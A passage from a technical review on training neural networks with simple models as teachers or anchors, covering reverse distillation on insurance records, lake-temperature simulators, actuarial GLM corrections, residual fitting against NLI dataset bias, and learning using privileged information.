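The error fades more slowly in groups with few true labels. Suppose that 90% of the labelled patients belong to a common group and 10% to a rare one, and that the student can adjust its predictions for the two groups separately. Each group contributes to the average loss in proportion to its size, so the factors become (1 − 0.9ε)^t for the common group and (1 − 0.1ε)^t for the rare one. After 50 steps at ε = 0.1, about 1% of the anchor's error remains in the common group and 61% in the rare one. A validation score averaged over all patients would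 hardly improve after that, so training might stop.

The error may not fade at all where there are no true labels. In a linear model, a fine-tuning step changes each weight in proportion to the values of its input. If an input is zero in every labelled case, fine-tuning leaves its weight unchanged. So if none of the labelled patients took a certain drug, the student keeps the anchor's estimate of that drug's effect. Deep networks share weights between inputs, so fine-tuning on some patients also changes the predictions for others. This can correct errors in cases without labels or create new ones.

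In the example with identical patients, the starting point eventually stops mattering because every starting value leads to the observed death rate. But a large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training labels about equally well and give different predictions on new cases. The starting point affects which of these settings training finds, so what the network learned from the anchor, including the anchor's mistakes, can survive fine-tuning.

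### Reverse distillation on insurance records

Kodialam and colleagues tested the two stages on the records of 121,593 people with Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the United States' public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They used 82,955 patients for training and 19,319 each for validation and testing. The models used records up to the end of 2016 to predict who would die (1.8% of patients), have surgery (57.8%) or enter hospital (8.5%) between April and September 2017.

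The anchor for each outcome was a logistic regression. Its 185,020 yes-or-no inputs recorded whether each of 37,004 medical codes (diagnoses, drugs, procedures and doctors' specialties) appeared in each of five time windows. The researchers fitted it with *L1 regularisation*, which adds a multiple of the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss and so pushes most weights to exactly zero. For hospitalisation, 1,009 inputs kept a non-zero weight.

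The student, SARD, reads up to 512 visits per patient. It represents each visit as a list of 300 numbers, adds information about the date, and uses *self-attention*, a mechanism that lets the representation of one visit include information from the others. Its input therefore includes which codes occurred together and when. The regression's windows discard much of this information.

If g is the regression's probability and f the network's, the pretraining loss is

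−c · g ln f − (1 − g) ln(1 − f)

where c is the number of training patients without the outcome divided by the number with it. With c = 1 this would be ordinary cross-entropy on a soft label. Other values of c move the minimum away from f = g, to the point where the network's odds f/(1 − f) are c times the regression's odds. For death c is about 55, so a soft label of 0.02 pulls the network towards 0.53.

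This factor doesn't change the ranking of patients, so it doesn't distort AUC, but the outputs are no longer ordinary probabilities. Fine-tuning uses the same factor. For a patient whose actual risk was about 4%, a network that fitted its loss perfectly would output 71.1%, the figure for the woman aged 90 or over in the earlier example. The regression's outputs also seem to have been too high, because a quarter of the patients who survived scored above 33%.

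During fine-tuning, the loss was the cross-entropy on the true labels plus α times the pretraining loss. The researchers tried α = 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and 0 performed best in validation every time. Once pretraining had set the initial weights, penalizing disagreement with the regression brought no further benefit. This is unsurprising given the best-weight formula for the penalty, because with 82,955 training patients, even α = 0.05 gives the regression as much influence as about 4,100 real patients. The researchers did not try values of α between 0 and 0.05. They also tested the penalty only on pretrained networks, so the results don't show how well it would have worked without pretraining.

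Kodialam and colleagues repeated the comparison with BEHRT, an earlier self-attention network for medical records, and with three altered versions of SARD. The scores are AUCs in per cent, without and then with pretraining on the regression:

| Model | Death | Surgery | Hospitalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (the anchor) | 83.4 | 79.2 | 73.1 |
| SARD | 85.0 → 85.6 | 82.7 → 83.1 | 72.7 → 74.3 |
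| BEHRT | 83.1 → 83.7 | 80.3 → 81.1 | 71.2 → 73.7 |
| SARD with a recurrent network in place of self-attention | 84.3 → 85.5 | 82.3 → 82.8 | 72.6 → 74.1 |
| SARD without self-attention | 84.3 → 85.3 | 79.9 → 81.6 | 73.2 → 74.1 |
| SARD with a simpler output stage | 83.1 → 84.2 | 81.6 → 82.4 | 72.0 → 74.2 |

Pretraining improved all fifteen scores, by between 0.4 and 2.5 points. The average gain was largest for hospitalisation, where four of the five networks had scored below the regression without pretraining. With pretraining, every network beat the regression on every outcome.

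Most of SARD's gain on hospitalisation seems to have brought it level with the regression. A second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, puts more emphasis on how many of the patients a model flags really have the outcome. By that measure, the network scored 0.159 without pretraining and 0.207 with it, and the regression scored 0.202. For death, the pretrained network scored 0.117, clearly better than the network trained from scratch (0.100) and the regression (0.099).

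Kodialam and colleagues also tried pretraining with masked language modelling, in which a network learns to fill in missing codes, but saw no gain on their data. They think reverse distillation works as a soft selection of inputs. The regression identifies the few useful codes among thousands, and the student starts out relying on them but can still use others. SARD did no better than the regression when it was restricted to the codes the regression had selected.

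Tests on artificial data supported the same explanation. Each case had 200 inputs, of which usually only four were informative. The researchers compared reverse distillation with ordinary training and with networks given only the inputs that a regression had selected. Reverse distillation helped most when few inputs were informative and when the two classes overlapped but were still partly separable.

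#### What survived the fine-tuning

After pretraining on the regression for death, and before any fine-tuning, the network ranked held-out patients much as the regression did. The rank correlation between the two models' outputs was 0.897, where 1 would mean an identical order. The network had therefore learned a close approximation of the regression rather than just memorising its outputs for the training patients.

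To trace the regression's influence further, Kodialam and colleagues examined the units in the network's last internal layer. They matched each unit to the regression input that correlated with it most strongly, and counted how many of the inputs with non-zero weights had at least one match:

| Network | Death (106 inputs) | Surgery (2,000) | Hospitalisation (1,009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining | 41 (39%) | 52 (3%) | 43 (4%) |
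| After pretraining | 71 (67%) | 86 (4%) | 161 (16%) |
| After fine-tuning | 71 (67%) | 69 (3%) | 144 (14%) |

Most of the matches remained after fine-tuning, even though the loss no longer included the regression. The effect for surgery was small from the start. The percentages also depend on layer size, because each unit counts towards only one input.

One unit in the network that predicts death kept much of what it learned in pretraining, though fine-tuning changed it. After pretraining, its correlations were 0.49 with a record of hearing loss and 0.41 with dementia. Fine-tuning lowered these to 0.40 and 0.32, and codes for hospital care became almost as prominent as dementia. An input that the regression used for a bad reason could presumably persist in the same way, because pretraining matches the regression's predictions regardless of why it used each input.

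The researchers also compared SARD with and without pretraining in 189 categories of patients, each defined by repeated diagnoses of a related condition. In each category, they set the threshold so that a model flagged half of the patients who entered hospital, and then measured the share of flagged patients who were actually hospitalised. Pretraining gave the better result in 147 categories and did not help in the other 42. In almost all of the 147, the regression also beat the network trained from scratch, which suggests that the student inherited the regression's strengths. These counts are less conclusive than they look, because one patient can belong to several categories and some categories contained as few as ten hospitalisations.

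The benefit of pretraining lasted. Kodialam and colleagues applied the models that predict death at three later dates, up to July 2018, without retraining them. The pretrained network stayed 0.6 points ahead of the network trained from scratch each time.

### A biased simulator of a lake

A stronger test of whether fine-tuning removes a teacher's errors needs a teacher that is badly wrong in known ways. Jia and colleagues had such a teacher, an uncalibrated simulator that calculates the water temperature at each depth of Lake Mendota from weather records.

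Because the simulator needs no temperature measurements, the researchers could generate a value for every day from 1980 to 2014 at every depth. They pretrained a recurrent network on these values and fine-tuned it on samples of the 8,037 real measurements in the training years. The test set was 5,121 measurements from November 1991 to May 2003. Both networks in the table also had a penalty for violating conservation of energy, so they differ only in the pretraining. The figures are root-mean-square errors in °C, averaged over repeated runs where the sample varied:

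| Measurements used | 0 | 16 | about 160 | about 1,600 | 8,037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator, fitted to the measurements | 2.95 | 2.62 | 2.42 | 2.32 | 1.84 |
| Network from scratch | – | 4.11 | 2.15 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
| Pretrained network | 2.46 | 2.06 | 1.59 | 1.40 | 1.38 |

With 16 measurements, the pretrained network was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. Pretraining also shortened the second stage from 150–200 passes through the data to 30–50. Its accuracy advantage narrowed from 2.05 °C with 16 measurements to about 0.09 °C with all of them, only slightly more than the variation between runs.

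The first column contains a surprise. Before any fine-tuning the student was already more accurate than its teacher, at 2.46 °C against 2.95 °C. Jia and colleagues traced this to the simulator's treatment of water layers, which split and merge as conditions change and so produce artificial swings in temperature at lower depths. The network learned a smoother version. In a further test they trained separate networks for the surface and for a depth of 9 metres:

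| Depth | Student's mimicry error | Student's true error | Simulator's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 0.85 | 1.93 | 1.88 |
| 9 m | 1.50 | 4.75 | 5.33 |

The student copied the simulator less closely at 9 metres, and its predictions there were 0.58 °C more accurate. At the surface, imperfect copying made them slightly worse. *Neural Emulator Superiority* describes a similar effect in networks trained on the output of crude numerical solvers of physical equations. These networks can be more accurate than the solvers they learned from when both are judged against a better solver. But the student's smoothing removed only the errors that were hard to learn. Most of the simulator's error at 9 metres remained, and correcting it required real measurements.

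#### Simulations of the wrong lake

Jia and colleagues then made the teacher worse on purpose. They simulated lakes shaped like a cone (close to the real lake's shape), a barrel and a martini glass, and another lake with weather from Florida, which is far warmer than Wisconsin.

| Simulation used for pretraining | 0 measurements | 16 | about 160 | about 1,600 | 8,037 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4.11 | 2.15 | 1.49 | 1.47 |
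| Cone | 2.47 | 2.06 | 1.60 | 1.45 | 1.37 |
| Barrel | 3.24 | 2.06 | 1.62 | 1.40 | 1.38 |
| Martini glass | 5.34 | 3.03 | 2.22 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| Florida weather | 9.11 | 2.60 | 1.76 | 1.47 | 1.39 |

After training on 16 measurements, the network pretrained on a barrel-shaped lake no longer had any extra error. Pretraining with the wrong water clarity also did no lasting harm. A network pretrained on a lake that was too dark had large errors between 6 and 12 metres, where temperature changes fastest, but after training on about 160 measurements it was as accurate as the others at all depths.

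Pretraining on the martini glass still helped with 16 measurements, but with 160 the network was no better than one trained from scratch, and it gained little after that. Florida's weather gave a far worse starting point than the martini glass but a better network at every later stage. The size of a teacher's error is evidently a poor guide to how much of it will remain in the trained network. One possible reason is that a warmer climate mostly shifts the general level of temperature, which a few measurements can correct, while the wrong shape distorts how temperature varies with depth.

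This mechanistic simulator contains physical knowledge that a small regression fitted to the same measurements would lack, so the size of the gain may not carry over to small anchors. The fading of the teacher's bias is more likely to carry over, because it depends on the second stage, where the student trains on true labels regardless of the kind of teacher.

### Simple theories as teachers

A theory from psychology comes closer to an anchor that people can read. In *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) predicted what share of people would choose one gamble over another. Their simple model, BEAST, compares the gambles' expected values and adds four named tendencies, such as assuming the worst outcome. They ran BEAST on about 100,000 invented problems, pretrained a network on its predictions, and fine-tuned the network on human choices.

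In a 2015 prediction competition with 60 training problems and 30 test problems, an ordinary neural network had a root-mean-square error of about 27 percentage points, compared with 10 for BEAST and 7 for the pretrained network. Comparisons on so few test problems are unreliable, as Bourgin and colleagues showed by repeatedly drawing small samples from a larger dataset. They therefore collected choices on 13,006 problems and trained on up to 80% of them.

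With 1% of that training set, the mean squared error was 0.039 for the network trained from scratch and 0.016 for the pretrained one. The difference fell to 0.0009 with 25% of the data and 0.0003 with half. With all of the data, the errors were 0.00947 from scratch and 0.00945 with pretraining. The network trained from scratch then had enough true labels to make up for the missing theory, though the pretrained one still needed less training.

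Hur, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Biokinetic Knowledge Priors for Data-Scarce Bioprocess Modeling*, used equations for the growth of bacteria. One of the simplest is the logistic equation

dN/dt = μN(1 − N/K)

where N is the density of cells, μ their growth rate and K the highest density that the conditions can support. The researchers generated artificial growth curves from equations of this kind, varying the parameters widely, and pretrained a plain neural network on them. They measured success by R², the share of variation that a model explains, on 11 datasets covering seven kinds of bacteria. The network scored 0.168 from scratch and about 0.515 after pretraining. Growth equations fitted directly to the data scored 0.204, so the pretrained network did far better than the equations or the network alone. Pretraining on random smooth curves was much less effective, which means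 that the content of the equations mattered.

Hur and colleagues also mixed simulated and real curves in the same training run, which gave a best R² of about 0.30. The comparison favours separate stages, but it doesn't test a fixed penalty because the simulated share fell to zero during training.

The experiment makes the anchor look better than it might elsewhere. Hur and colleagues removed every curve that a standard growth equation fitted poorly (R² below 0.4) and left out three datasets on which no model did well, which excluded many of the cases in which the teacher would be most misleading. The plain network's average was also low largely because it failed badly on a few datasets, so a typical gain would be smaller than the average gain.

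Pretraining on simulations has also helped in physics. *RealPDEBench* (2026) is a benchmark that pairs simulations with laboratory measurements of systems such as flowing fluids and combustion. Networks pretrained on the simulations and fine-tuned on the measurements had lower errors than networks trained only on the same measurements. In most cases, fine-tuning also took fewer updates to match the best result of training on measurements alone.

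### Too little fine-tuning, or too much

Some researchers leave out the second stage. In *Simulation as Supervision*, Dudley, Magdaleno and colleagues (2025) trained networks entirely on simulated epidemics and applied them directly to real ones. Trained on a wide range of simulations, including lockdowns, seasonal effects and delayed reporting, their network forecast early COVID-19 deaths with 35% less error than repeating the latest figure. The median model in the forecasting hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had 13% less error than the same baseline.

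They then restricted the simulations to a textbook model that moves people through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered. That model does not include lockdowns, and the network had no true labels from which to learn their effect, so it forecast unchecked exponential growth in places where lockdowns had already slowed the disease.

In *Learning From Simulators*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2025) mathematically split the error of a simulation-trained network into a part the network can learn to remove and a part due to the mismatch between simulator and reality. More simulated cases reduce only the first part. Reducing the second requires a better simulator or real labels.

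Even without fine-tuning, though, a wrong theory may do less harm in pretraining than in a penalty. Dudley and colleagues forecast outbreaks of dengue, which mosquitoes spread, with a network trained on simulations of diseases that pass directly between people. Its error was 57% lower than that of a network trained on real dengue data with a penalty for violating the equations of person-to-person spread. This comparison favoured pretraining because the simulations were more varied than the equations in the penalty. But a January 2026 revision of the study reports the same advantage for pretraining when both methods used only the incorrect equations. Dudley and colleagues attribute it to the pretrained network being free to learn general patterns of an epidemic without having to satisfy any one equation.

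When real data are very scarce, fine-tuning can cause the student to overfit the few true labels and lose what it learned from the teacher. *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting* (2026) addresses this by using different learning rates for different parts of a network, so that the parts most in need of adjustment change fastest. Bourgin and colleagues used a single rate for fine-tuning, a thousand times smaller than the one for ordinary training. Such measures slow all changes to the protected weights, so they preserve the teacher's errors along with its knowledge. Distinguishing the two requires true labels from cases where the teacher is wrong.

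## Adding a learned correction to the simple model

With an additive correction, the simple model stays in use after training. A neural network outputs an adjustment for each case, and the combined model adds it to the simple model's prediction. Much of the work on this design comes from motor insurance. Havrylenko and Heger (2022) explain in *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* that insurers prefer to improve their existing pricing models gradually because they do not want large price changes.

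### The combined actuarial neural network

An insurer's generalized linear model (GLM) for claim frequency is usually a product of factors. It might start from 0.08 claims a year, multiply by 1.5 for a young driver and by 1.2 for a powerful car, and so predict 0.144. On a logarithmic scale the factors become terms in a sum. In 2019, Mario Wüthrich and Michael Merz proposed adding one more term, the output f(x) of a neural network, and named the result the *Combined Actuarial Neural Network*:

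ln λ(x) = ln λ_GLM(x) + f(x)

The predicted claim rate λ is therefore the GLM's rate multiplied by e^f. If the network outputs f = −0.1 for this driver, e^f is 0.905 and the predicted rate falls from 0.144 to 0.130.

Havrylenko and Heger start training with all the weights in the network's output layer at zero. The correction f is then zero for every policy, so the combined model makes the same predictions as the GLM. Training changes f to reduce the error on observed claims. The GLM stays frozen and the method uses only its predictions, so it works even without access to the GLM's formula.

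Other versions let the simple part change during training. Duval, Boucher and Pigeon (2023), in *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data*, start the simple part's coefficients at their usual best fit and then train them together with the network. Their data covered 117,268 contracts from a Canadian insurer and nearly 118 million car trips. The simple part used 11 traditional factors, such as the age of the vehicle and the driver's years of experience. The network also received 71 numbers describing when, how far and how fast people drove. The combined models outperformed simple models that used 13 hand-made summaries of the same trips. A correction can use information that the simple part cannot easily handle.

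Holvoet and colleagues tested an intermediate version. The GLM's coefficients stay frozen, but training chooses how much weight its prediction receives:

ln λ(x) = w₁ · ln λ_GLM(x) + w₂ · f(x) + b

They call this correction *flexible*, and they call it *fixed* when w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0.

The choice affects what people can learn from the model. With a frozen GLM and a fixed correction, every price is a figure from the insurer's table multiplied by a single factor from the network. An actuary can see that the network lowered this driver's predicted claim rate by 9.5%, but not why. The GLM's factor of 1.5 for young drivers may no longer describe the full effect of being young, because the network can also use age. A flexible correction also changes the strength of the GLM's factors. With w₁ = 0.8, a factor of 1.5 has the effect of a factor of 1.38.

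If the GLM's coefficients can change too, the split between the GLM and the network is partly arbitrary. Adding 0.1 to the coefficient for young drivers and subtracting 0.1 from the network's output for them leaves every prediction the same, so the coefficients no longer have a fixed meaning.

### How much of the anchor's error remains

Suppose a large group of identical policies has a true rate of 0.15 claims a year and the GLM predicts 0.10. The loss for claim counts has a slope with respect to f equal to the predicted minus the observed number of claims. For a year of cover, that is on average

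0.10 · e^f − 0.15

The slope is zero when e^f = 1.5, or f = 0.405, where the prediction is exactly right. The anchor sets the starting point, but the loss does not reward staying close to it. A fixed penalty for moving away from it would leave a constant share of the anchor's error, however much data arrived.

Correcting the GLM can take a lot of data, though. If the network estimates f separately for one group, the standard error is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the number of claims, which is 0.2 with 25 claims and 0.05 with 400. A GLM error of 10% is therefore hard to tell from chance until the group has produced about 400 claims, which takes 4,000 years of cover at 0.10 claims a year. As in fine-tuning, stopping early tends to preserve the anchor's error in rare groups.

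### Capping the correction

An insurer might want a guarantee that no price departs far from its published table. Neither a penalty nor early stopping gives one, because both allow large departures in individual cases. A cap does. One way to build it is to replace f with

c · tanh(f/c)

where tanh is a smooth function that stays between −1 and 1, and c is the cap. With c = 0.2, an output of 0.05 passes almost unchanged as 0.049, but the correction can never go beyond ±0.2. Since e^(−0.2) = 0.82 and e^0.2 = 1.22, the price stays between 18% below and 22% above the simple model's. This holds for every possible input, including cases unlike any in the training data.

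The cap also prevents the correction from fully fixing the simple model's larger errors. In the group with a true rate of 0.15 and a GLM prediction of 0.10, the capped model can predict at most 0.122, which is about 19% too low, no matter how many claims arrive. Cases where the correction reaches its cap are worth examining because the simple model may be badly wrong there.

The guarantee holds only if the simple part and its weight stay fixed. In the flexible version, changing w₁ can move a price away from the GLM's even when f is zero. If the GLM's coefficients are trainable, the cap limits how far a price can be from the retrained GLM's, not from the one in the insurer's original table.

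### A benchmark on four insurance datasets

Holvoet and colleagues compared these designs on motor insurance data from Australia (67,856 policies), Belgium (163,212), France (668,897) and Norway (183,999). They added corrections to two baselines. One was a carefully built GLM, and the other was *boosted trees*, an ensemble of up to several thousand decision trees in which each tree corrects the ones before it. They divided each dataset into six parts and tested on each part in turn.

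Their measure for claim counts was the *Poisson deviance*, the average of 2[y ln(y/λ) − (y − λ)], where y is the observed number of claims and λ the prediction. Lower is better, but even a perfect model scores well above zero because claims are rare and largely a matter of chance. If every policy had a true rate of 0.1, a model that knew this would still score about 0.47. Small differences can therefore matter. The table averages the six test results:

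| Model | Australia | Belgium | France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 0.3745 | 0.5319 | 0.2443 | 0.2701 |
| Plain neural network | 0.3755 | 0.5327 | 0.2407 | 0.2718 |
| GLM with fixed correction | 0.3746 | 0.5316 | 0.2439 | 0.2701 |
| GLM with flexible correction | 0.3730 | 0.5294 | 0.2421 | 0.2701 |
| Boosted trees | 0.3740 | 0.5300 | 0.2407 | 0.2701 |
| Boosted trees with fixed correction | 0.3740 | 0.5300 | 0.2407 | 0.2701 |
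| Boosted trees with flexible correction | 0.3726 | 0.5288 | 0.2394 | 0.2701 |

The plain network beat the GLM only on the French dataset, which was the largest. The flexible correction improved the GLM in three countries, and in Australia and Belgium the corrected GLM also scored better than the uncorrected boosted trees. In Norway, where the models had only four inputs, no correction helped. Correcting the boosted trees gave the best scores in the other countries, but people cannot read an anchor made of so many trees.

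On the French data, the fixed correction achieved only about an eighth of the plain network's improvement over the GLM, and the flexible correction about three fifths. A network added to a GLM can express any prediction that the same network could make alone, so the shortfall must come from training, and early stopping is one possible cause. The set-up also matters. Havrylenko and Heger used a fixed correction on nearly the same data, with a different GLM and a single test set, and reduced the deviance by 3%, from 0.3749 to 0.3636.

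The data on average claim size had far fewer examples (4,624 in Australia and 24,944 in France), and no design consistently performed best, but the GLM made the results more stable. In one of the six French tests, the plain network's deviance was 2.55, compared with 2.09 for both the GLM and the GLM with a fixed correction.

#### Whether the prices add up

An insurer also needs its predictions to add up to the total cost of claims. A GLM for claim counts does this automatically on the data used to fit it, which actuaries call the *balance property*. Networks generally lack this property because their training stops early. Havrylenko and Heger found that the imbalance was very small for a network added to a GLM. Actuaries can remove it by refitting the network's last layer as a GLM.

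Holvoet and colleagues multiplied predicted claim frequency by predicted claim size and compared the totals with actual losses on the test data. They did this for the GLM, the boosted trees and the boosted trees with a flexible correction, but not for the plain network or the corrected GLM:

| Predicted losses as a share of actual losses | Australia | Belgium | France | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
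| GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Boosted trees | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Boosted trees with flexible correction | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In France, the correction nearly eliminated a 5% shortfall. In Belgium, it made the predicted total less accurate, even though it improved the deviance for claim counts. The corrected model's predictions fell about €745,000 short of the €26.5 million in losses, compared with about €66,000 for the GLM.

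### Finding what the simple model lacks

A GLM treats each input's effect as a separate factor unless an actuary adds an *interaction*, a term that lets the effect of one input depend on another. With 40 inputs there are 780 possible pairs, so testing them all is slow. Looking for interactions in a trained correction is faster, because the correction should contain the patterns the GLM missed.

Havrylenko and Heger search for these in three steps. They train a correction to the existing GLM, rank the pairs of inputs that the network seems to combine, and then test the top pairs in small GLMs. The ranking uses only the network's weights. For inputs a and b, the score is

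s(a, b) = Σ_j ζ_j · min(|W_ja|, |W_jb|)

where W_ja is the weight from input a to unit j in the first hidden layer, and ζ_j measures how strongly that unit can influence the output. Taking the minimum ensures that a unit counts only if it uses both inputs. With ζ_j = 2, a unit with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 adds 0.2 to the score, while one with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 adds 1.

To test the method, the researchers generated two million artificial policies with ten inputs and two known interactions, x₄x₅ and x₅²x₆, and omitted both from the GLM. The method ranked the two true pairs first and second, with scores of 70.0 and 37.3. A false pair, x₄ and x₆, followed closely at 34.8, probably because both inputs interact with x₅. Adding x₄x₅ to the GLM reduced its deviance on test data from 0.3314 to 0.3134. A second round identified x₅ and x₆, but adding their product, x₅x₆, brought no further improvement.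 Adding the correct form, x₅²x₆, lowered the deviance to 0.3104, so people still have to find the form of an interaction after the network identifies the right pair of inputs.

The results on the French data were less clear. The network ranked the interaction between vehicle age and *bonus-malus* (a score based on the driver's claims history) as the strongest. When the researchers tested the top ten pairs, each reduced the deviance on the test data by the same amount, from 0.3749 to 0.3696. Ten different interactions are unlikely to be equally useful, so much of this gain may have had another source. Two standard criteria for choosing between models then led to different pairs, one to bonus-malus with region and the other to vehicle age with fuel type. On real data, the method produces a shortlist of interactions for an actuary to investigate.

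Holvoet and colleagues then built a new GLM from what their best combined model had learned. For France, it contained nine interactions that the original GLM lacked. On one test set its deviance was 0.2738, compared with 0.2761 for the original GLM and 0.2695 for the combined model, so it kept about a third of the combined model's improvement while remaining readable by people. In Australia and Belgium the gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

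### Training against a misleading simple model

In 2019, two groups of language researchers used the same sum for the opposite purpose, to train a complex model that did not rely on the misleading cues their simple models used. They added the simple model to the complex one during training and removed it afterwards.

Their main example was *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In MNLI, a standard training set, when two sentences share many words, one usually follows from the other, so a model can score well by counting shared words. Such a model will wrongly predict that "The lawyer visited the doctor" follows from "The doctor visited the lawyer".

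Consider sentence pairs with high overlap, and suppose that 90% of them have the label "follows". A simple model that sees only the overlap gives them a probability of 0.9. The main model starts at 0.5, which adds nothing on the scale of log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), so the combined probability is also 0.9. The slope of the loss with respect to the main model's log-odds is the combined probability minus the label. Averaged over the group, it is

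0.9 · (0.9 − 1) + 0.1 · (0.9 − 0) = 0

Training on these pairs therefore does not push the main model to learn the overlap cue. Without the simple model, the average slope would be −0.4, and the main model would learn to predict "follows" whenever the overlap is high. In insurance, likewise, training does not push a correction to learn what the GLM already predicts well, so removing the GLM from a finished combined model would remove that information from the prices.

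He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, applied this to BERT, then a leading language model. They tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs with high word overlap in which the second sentence often does not follow from the first. They scored the "does not follow" cases by F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many such cases a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. Training with a simple model of word overlap raised BERT's scores on the three types of sentence in HANS from 7.8 to 70.9, from 0.4 to 41.2 and from 11.9 to 61.0. Accuracy on ordinary MNLI sentences fell from 84.5% to 81.7%.

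He and colleagues point out that the main model learns nothing if the simple model predicts every training label perfectly, because the slope is then zero for every example.

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, tested the idea on more tasks and found a different problem. The main model can learn to cancel out the simple model's prediction when it can detect that the cue is unreliable. In one test with three possible answers, an artificial cue carried no information in some recognisable cases. In those cases, the main model gave the answer suggested by the cue a probability of 22.5% instead of the correct 33%, so it was biased against the cue once the simple model was removed. The researchers therefore let the main model set how much weight the simple model receives in each case. The main model often set this weight close to zero and learned the cue itself,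 so they added a loss term to discourage this.

The table gives scores on tests where the cue misleads, with scores on ordinary test data in brackets where available:

| Task | Ordinary training | Plain sum | Chosen weight with extra loss term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | 39.2 | 39.9 | 52.1 |
| Questions about a text with distracting sentences | 42.5 (80.6) | 47.2 (78.6) | 51.8 (75.9) |
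| Trivia questions about places, with none in training | 41.2 (59.3) | 44.4 (60.0) | 47.8 (57.7) |
| HANS, with BERT | 62.4 (84.2) | 67.9 (83.0) | 66.2 (84.0) |

The last column is probably too favourable, because Clark and colleagues used the test data to set the strength of the extra term. On HANS, giving less weight to training examples that the simple model got right scored 69.2, better than either sum.

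The formula is the same whether the simple model contains knowledge worth keeping or a cue worth removing, so the designer has to know which it is, and accuracy on familiar data is not enough to tell. The word-overlap model of He and colleagues never gave a correct "does not follow" answer on HANS, even though its accuracy on MNLI was 65.4%, compared with 35.4% for always giving the most common answer. Removing a simple model that contains real knowledge also harms the main model. When the researchers used a broader simple model that took all the words in both sentences into account, a weaker main model's accuracy on MNLI fell from 72.2% to 56.3%.

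A single simple model can have both sensible and misleading weights. The pneumonia regression from Lipton's example might have sensible weights for most inputs and a misleading one for asthma. A designer could keep the sensible weights in the finished model and include the asthma weight only during training, so that relearning it would do little to reduce the network's training error. Patients with asthma would then get roughly the same predicted risk as similar patients without it. That may still be too low, but the model would no longer treat asthma as protective.

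## Teachers that see information the student will lack

An additive correction can use information that the simple model lacks, such as records of how people drive. In another arrangement, the teacher has the extra information. For example, a hospital's archive may hold a pathologist's report for every biopsy image, but a screening program must classify a new image before anyone has written a report. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) described this as *learning using privileged information*. Each training case has an ordinary input x (the image), a privileged input x* (the report) and a label y (cancer or not). After training, the student receives only x.

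Privileged information often becomes available only after the prediction is made. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, gives the example of using a patient's current symptoms to predict the outcome of a treatment a year later. The patient's symptoms over the next three months are privileged information.

### The claim of faster learning

Vapnik and Vashist worked with *support vector machines*, which draw a boundary between two classes. If no boundary separates the training cases perfectly, each case gets a *slack*, a number for how far it falls short of the correct side. The upper bound on the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases, compared with 1/n when a boundary does separate them perfectly. Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) point out in *Unifying Distillation and Privileged Information* that, leaving constants aside, 1,000 cases at the faster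 rate give the same guarantee as a million at the slower one.

If a teacher supplied the slacks, the student would know how much error to allow for each case, and the problem would become as easy as a separable one. People can't supply these numbers, so Vapnik and Vashist's SVM+ estimates them from the privileged information with a second function, the *correcting function*.

The faster rate holds only if the correcting functions are much simpler than the student's possible boundaries and the privileged information makes them quick to learn. Pechyony and Vapnik (2010) set out conditions for a related algorithm in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*. In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) object that the justification for SVM+ does not extend beyond support vector machines, so it does not cover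 neural networks. The rate also describes only how quickly the student approaches the best rule it can express using x, and faster learning cannot recover information that is absent from the image.

### Generalized distillation

Lopez-Paz and colleagues replaced the slacks with soft labels, so that the method works with any kind of model. Their *generalized distillation* has three steps:

1. Train a teacher to predict y from x*.
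2. Record the teacher's probability s for each training case, softened by a temperature if desired.
3. Train a student h, which sees only x, to minimise (1 − w)·L(y, h(x)) + w·L(s, h(x)).

As in the penalty method, w = 1 means that the student learns only from the teacher.

When the teacher's input x* is the same as the student's input x and the teacher is much more flexible than the student, the method is the ordinary distillation of Hinton and colleagues. When x* is a richer description than x and the teacher is much simpler than the student, it is Vapnik's privileged learning. A simple teacher can learn from few cases when the description already captures many of the distinctions relevant to the task. A pathologist's vocabulary, for example, is specialised for tissue, whereas pixels can equally well depict buildings.

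Lopez-Paz and colleagues compare two bounds on the student's error, with constants omitted:

- from true labels: C_S/√n + e_S
- from the teacher: (C_S + C_T)/n^r + e_T + e_L

C_S and C_T measure the flexibility of the student and the teacher. e_S and e_T are the errors left because neither can express the truth exactly, and e_L is the error left because the student cannot express the teacher exactly. The exponent r lies between ½ and 1. The researchers assume r is usually above ½ because a soft label contains more information than a yes-or-no label, but they do not prove this.

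Suppose C_S = 10, C_T = 1, r = 1, e_S = 0 and e_T + e_L = 0.05. With 100 cases, the bounds are 1.00 for learning from labels and 0.16 for learning from the teacher. The two bounds are equal at about 40,000 cases. With a million cases, they are 0.01 for labels and 0.05 for the teacher. So w should fall as data accumulate, as the anchor weight should.

### The student learns an average

Many training cases can have the same x and different values of x*. The teacher gives them different probabilities g(x*), but the student has to give them all the same probability h(x). Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so the student's average loss on these cases is

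E[CE(g(x*), h(x)) | x] = CE(ḡ(x), h(x)), where ḡ(x) = E[g(x*) | x]

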